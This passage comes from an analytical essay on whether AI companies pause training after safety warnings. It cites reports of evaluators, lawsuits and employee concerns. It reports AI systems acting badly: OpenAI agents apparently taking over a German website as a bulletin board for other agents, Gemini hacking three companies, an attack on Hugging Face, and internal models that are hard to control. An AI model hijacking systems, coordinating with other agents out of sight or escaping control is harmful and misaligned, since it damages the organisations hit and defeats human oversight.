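In at least one publicly known case, OpenAI released an Astra model after outside testers told the company they could not determine whether it was safe. In other cases, outsiders may not hear about the warning. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* carries a Reuters account of OpenAI agents taking over a German website and using it as a bulletin board for other agents. OpenAI officials kept the incident quiet. KTVU reports that Google's Gemini AI hacked three companies in May and that Google disclosed this in September, only after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal.

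Anthropic and Meta had similar incidents during the summer, but KTVU's timeline doesn't mention either of them, or Google, halting training in response. Amodei considered the incidents at other companies less severe than the attack on Hugging Face, which could justify a milder response. Yet he also wrote that every leading company should act as if that attack had happened to it. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting outside evaluators. About eleven weeks later, it announced its six-week training delay and said that no incident had prompted the delay.

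Evaluators could make it easier to see when a company decides not to pause. OpenAI has agreed to give four organisations access to internal models, data and staff discussions, and METR will concentrate on the company's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz complains that companies are not giving evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. California's lawsuit against OpenAI over 80 alleged incidents involving a loss of control could also bring out evidence. The state accuses the company of putting growth before safety.

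Even a complete record of the companies' decisions would not show whether a binding promise would have worked better, because no comparable company was bound by one during these months. Anthropic had withdrawn its pause commitment in February, before the summer's incidents. A bound company might have stopped sooner and prevented some of those incidents, or it might have paused for months over a false alarm.

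Employees know more than outsiders about what companies decide in private, and some are worried. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The models were far more capable than the public ones and had been hard to control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

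This account partly supports both sides. Neither company had released the models that worried its staff, which is what good judgement should achieve. But both had built them, and a model that is hard to control can be dangerous before anyone outside the company uses it. If the employees who wanted training to stop are right, managers have already continued training when they should have paused, and nobody could have learned this from the public record of pauses.
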